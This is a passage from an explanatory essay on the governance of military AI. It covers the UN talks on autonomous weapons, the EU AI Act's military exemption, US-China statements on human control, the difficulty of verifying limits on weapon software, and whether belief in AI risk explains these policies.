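The final agreement kept the two-year period but replaced the word "negotiate" with "elaborate". Government experts will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews reported.

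The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its argument, based on the law of war, is that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to spare civilians. Anews reports that the UN human rights office also worries about accountability and about criminals and armed groups getting the weapons. Governments that oppose a treaty generally answer that existing law is enough. A person who thinks superintelligence is impossible could take either side.

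Russia and the United States both opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Diplomats accused Russia of using procedural objections to waste time, but some said the Americans were looking for a compromise. Israel also opposed the push for quick, binding rules. *The Guardian* listed the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR listed France and Germany among those demanding a strict timetable for binding rules.

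### Voluntary principles and an exemption

Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits on its responsible use, which produce voluntary declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul a year later, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and that the United States and China did not. The principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments wanted responsible limits but were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

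The European Union has some of the world's strictest AI laws. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include loss of control. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) writes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a dispute in Europe like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would therefore have "no regulator to reach". A European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

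The EU based the exemption on who has legal authority over military AI, which had little to do with how dangerous the technology is. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The second argument is weaker because governments have not agreed in Geneva on what international law should require. The exemption shows that lawmakers can take the risks of frontier models seriously and still exempt military uses.

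### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to accounts both governments published. This written political commitment does not legally bind either country, and neither has agreed to inspections. It covers only the decision, not the warning systems that inform it.

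The results of the talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 are less clear. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's written account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase is one government's description of the meeting and doesn't specifically mention weapons.

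Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. If Bessent was right, the promise would go far beyond the one from 2024, because it would cover ordinary targeting as well as nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to reconcile with the American doctrine from April, which foresees fully autonomous systems. Either government could easily reinterpret such a broad oral promise, for example by later saying that "involved" meant only that a person had switched the weapon on.

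### Why software limits are hard to verify

Even a written promise may not reassure a rival who can't check it. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20, but still allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this case with AI, where nobody has a comparable instrument to detect what a model will do.

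A treaty that allowed drones to find targets but required a person to approve each attack would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval could have the same body, camera and chip as one that doesn't. An inspector could examine the software but couldn't know what the army would install the next day. Even with a complete copy of a drone's neural network, the inspector might not be able to tell how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside such networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say the current methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

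Inspections could also expose an army's weaknesses. For example, a rival that studied a drone's recognition software could work out which camouflage would fool the drone.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. These reduce suspicion through openness and cooperation, without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. For example, two navies could tell each other how they test autonomous boats and set up a hotline for accidents. This would make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to deploy a dangerous weapon.

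Negotiators could also limit behaviour that outsiders can see. If a rule required autonomous boats to stay ten kilometres away from another country's crewed ships, that country's navy could measure the distance by radar without reading the boats' code.

Another approach would be to check human approval after an attack. Each time an operator approved a target, the weapon's computer would save a record and calculate a short code from it. An altered record would produce a different code. The army would immediately send the code to a neutral organisation and keep the record secret. If a rival disputed an attack, inspectors could ask for that one record and see whether it matched its code. They would catch later tampering, but they couldn't detect a false entry made at the time or an operator who had approved targets without looking at them. The records that the Senate committee wants weapons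 to keep would be a first step towards such a system, although the committee intends them for supervision by the US military itself.

States can sometimes enforce arms control rules without inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that during a war, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than international disapproval does, and that this helps explain why they have mostly avoided chemical weapons. But a country can retaliate only if it knows that its enemy broke the rule. It could recognise a poison gas attack from the victims' injuries, but it couldn't tell from an explosion whether a person had approved the strike.

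### Does belief explain the pattern?

The following table compares the main rules and proposals:

| Rule or proposal | Main backers | Main stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon under Biden | Preventing unintended attacks | Pentagon policy, update ordered |
| NSPM-11 | Trump | Military advantage | Presidential order |
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons | Reed, Coons and their committee | Human responsibility and the law of war | Not yet law |
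| Treaty on autonomous weapons | More than 95 countries and the Red Cross | Law of war and ethics | Undecided until at least 2028 |
| Military exemption in the AI Act | European Union | National responsibility for security | Law |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Keeping the decision with people | Written statement, not binding |

None of these rules has an AI catastrophe as its main stated reason. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so it also helps to look at what happened when a government's beliefs changed. The Biden administration took catastrophic AI risk much more seriously than Trump's does. Under Trump, the United States replaced the 2024 memorandum and declined to sign the summit principles, which is consistent with beliefs about the risk affecting policy. But Trump had other reasons to do both, including his hostility to Biden's policies and his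 wish to adopt military AI faster. American policy hardly changed on the most demanding proposal, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration had also opposed.

Military power explains that opposition better. CNAS reviewed earlier attempts at arms control and found that states' willingness to accept limits depends most on a weapon's military value. The United States, Russia and Israel make advanced weapons and would lose more from a ban than countries without them. Alliances may have influenced Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, but alliances can't explain why Washington and Moscow were on the same side.

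Military value also helps explain why governments promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches but resist similar promises about drones. CNAS finds that agreements work best when the limits are clear and few countries have to cooperate. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, the rule that a person must decide whether to launch is fairly easy to understand, and most leaders don't want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. Drones are cheap and useful, many countries make them, and governments can't agree on what counts as human control.

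Domestic politics matters more in Congress. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both versions of the bill as partly an attempt to rein in the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Votes on the whole bill are weak evidence of anyone's view of AI. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat who helped shape the Senate's AI rules, voted against the bill that contained them, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he objected to its $1.15 trillion cost.

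American policy does seem to follow one part of the premise, the claim that AI will be transformative. Trump's memorandum begins with it, and a request for $55 billion suggests that officials mean it. Officials also accept some of the danger when it comes from a rival. In May Michael warned senators that Chinese companies were copying American models and removing the guardrails, so that people could use the copies as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. "So the threat is real," he said. Four months later he was dismissing the predictions of AI doom. He wanted the United States to respond to the Chinese copies by extending its lead in chips, power and investment, so he treated even a danger he considered serious as a reason to move faster.
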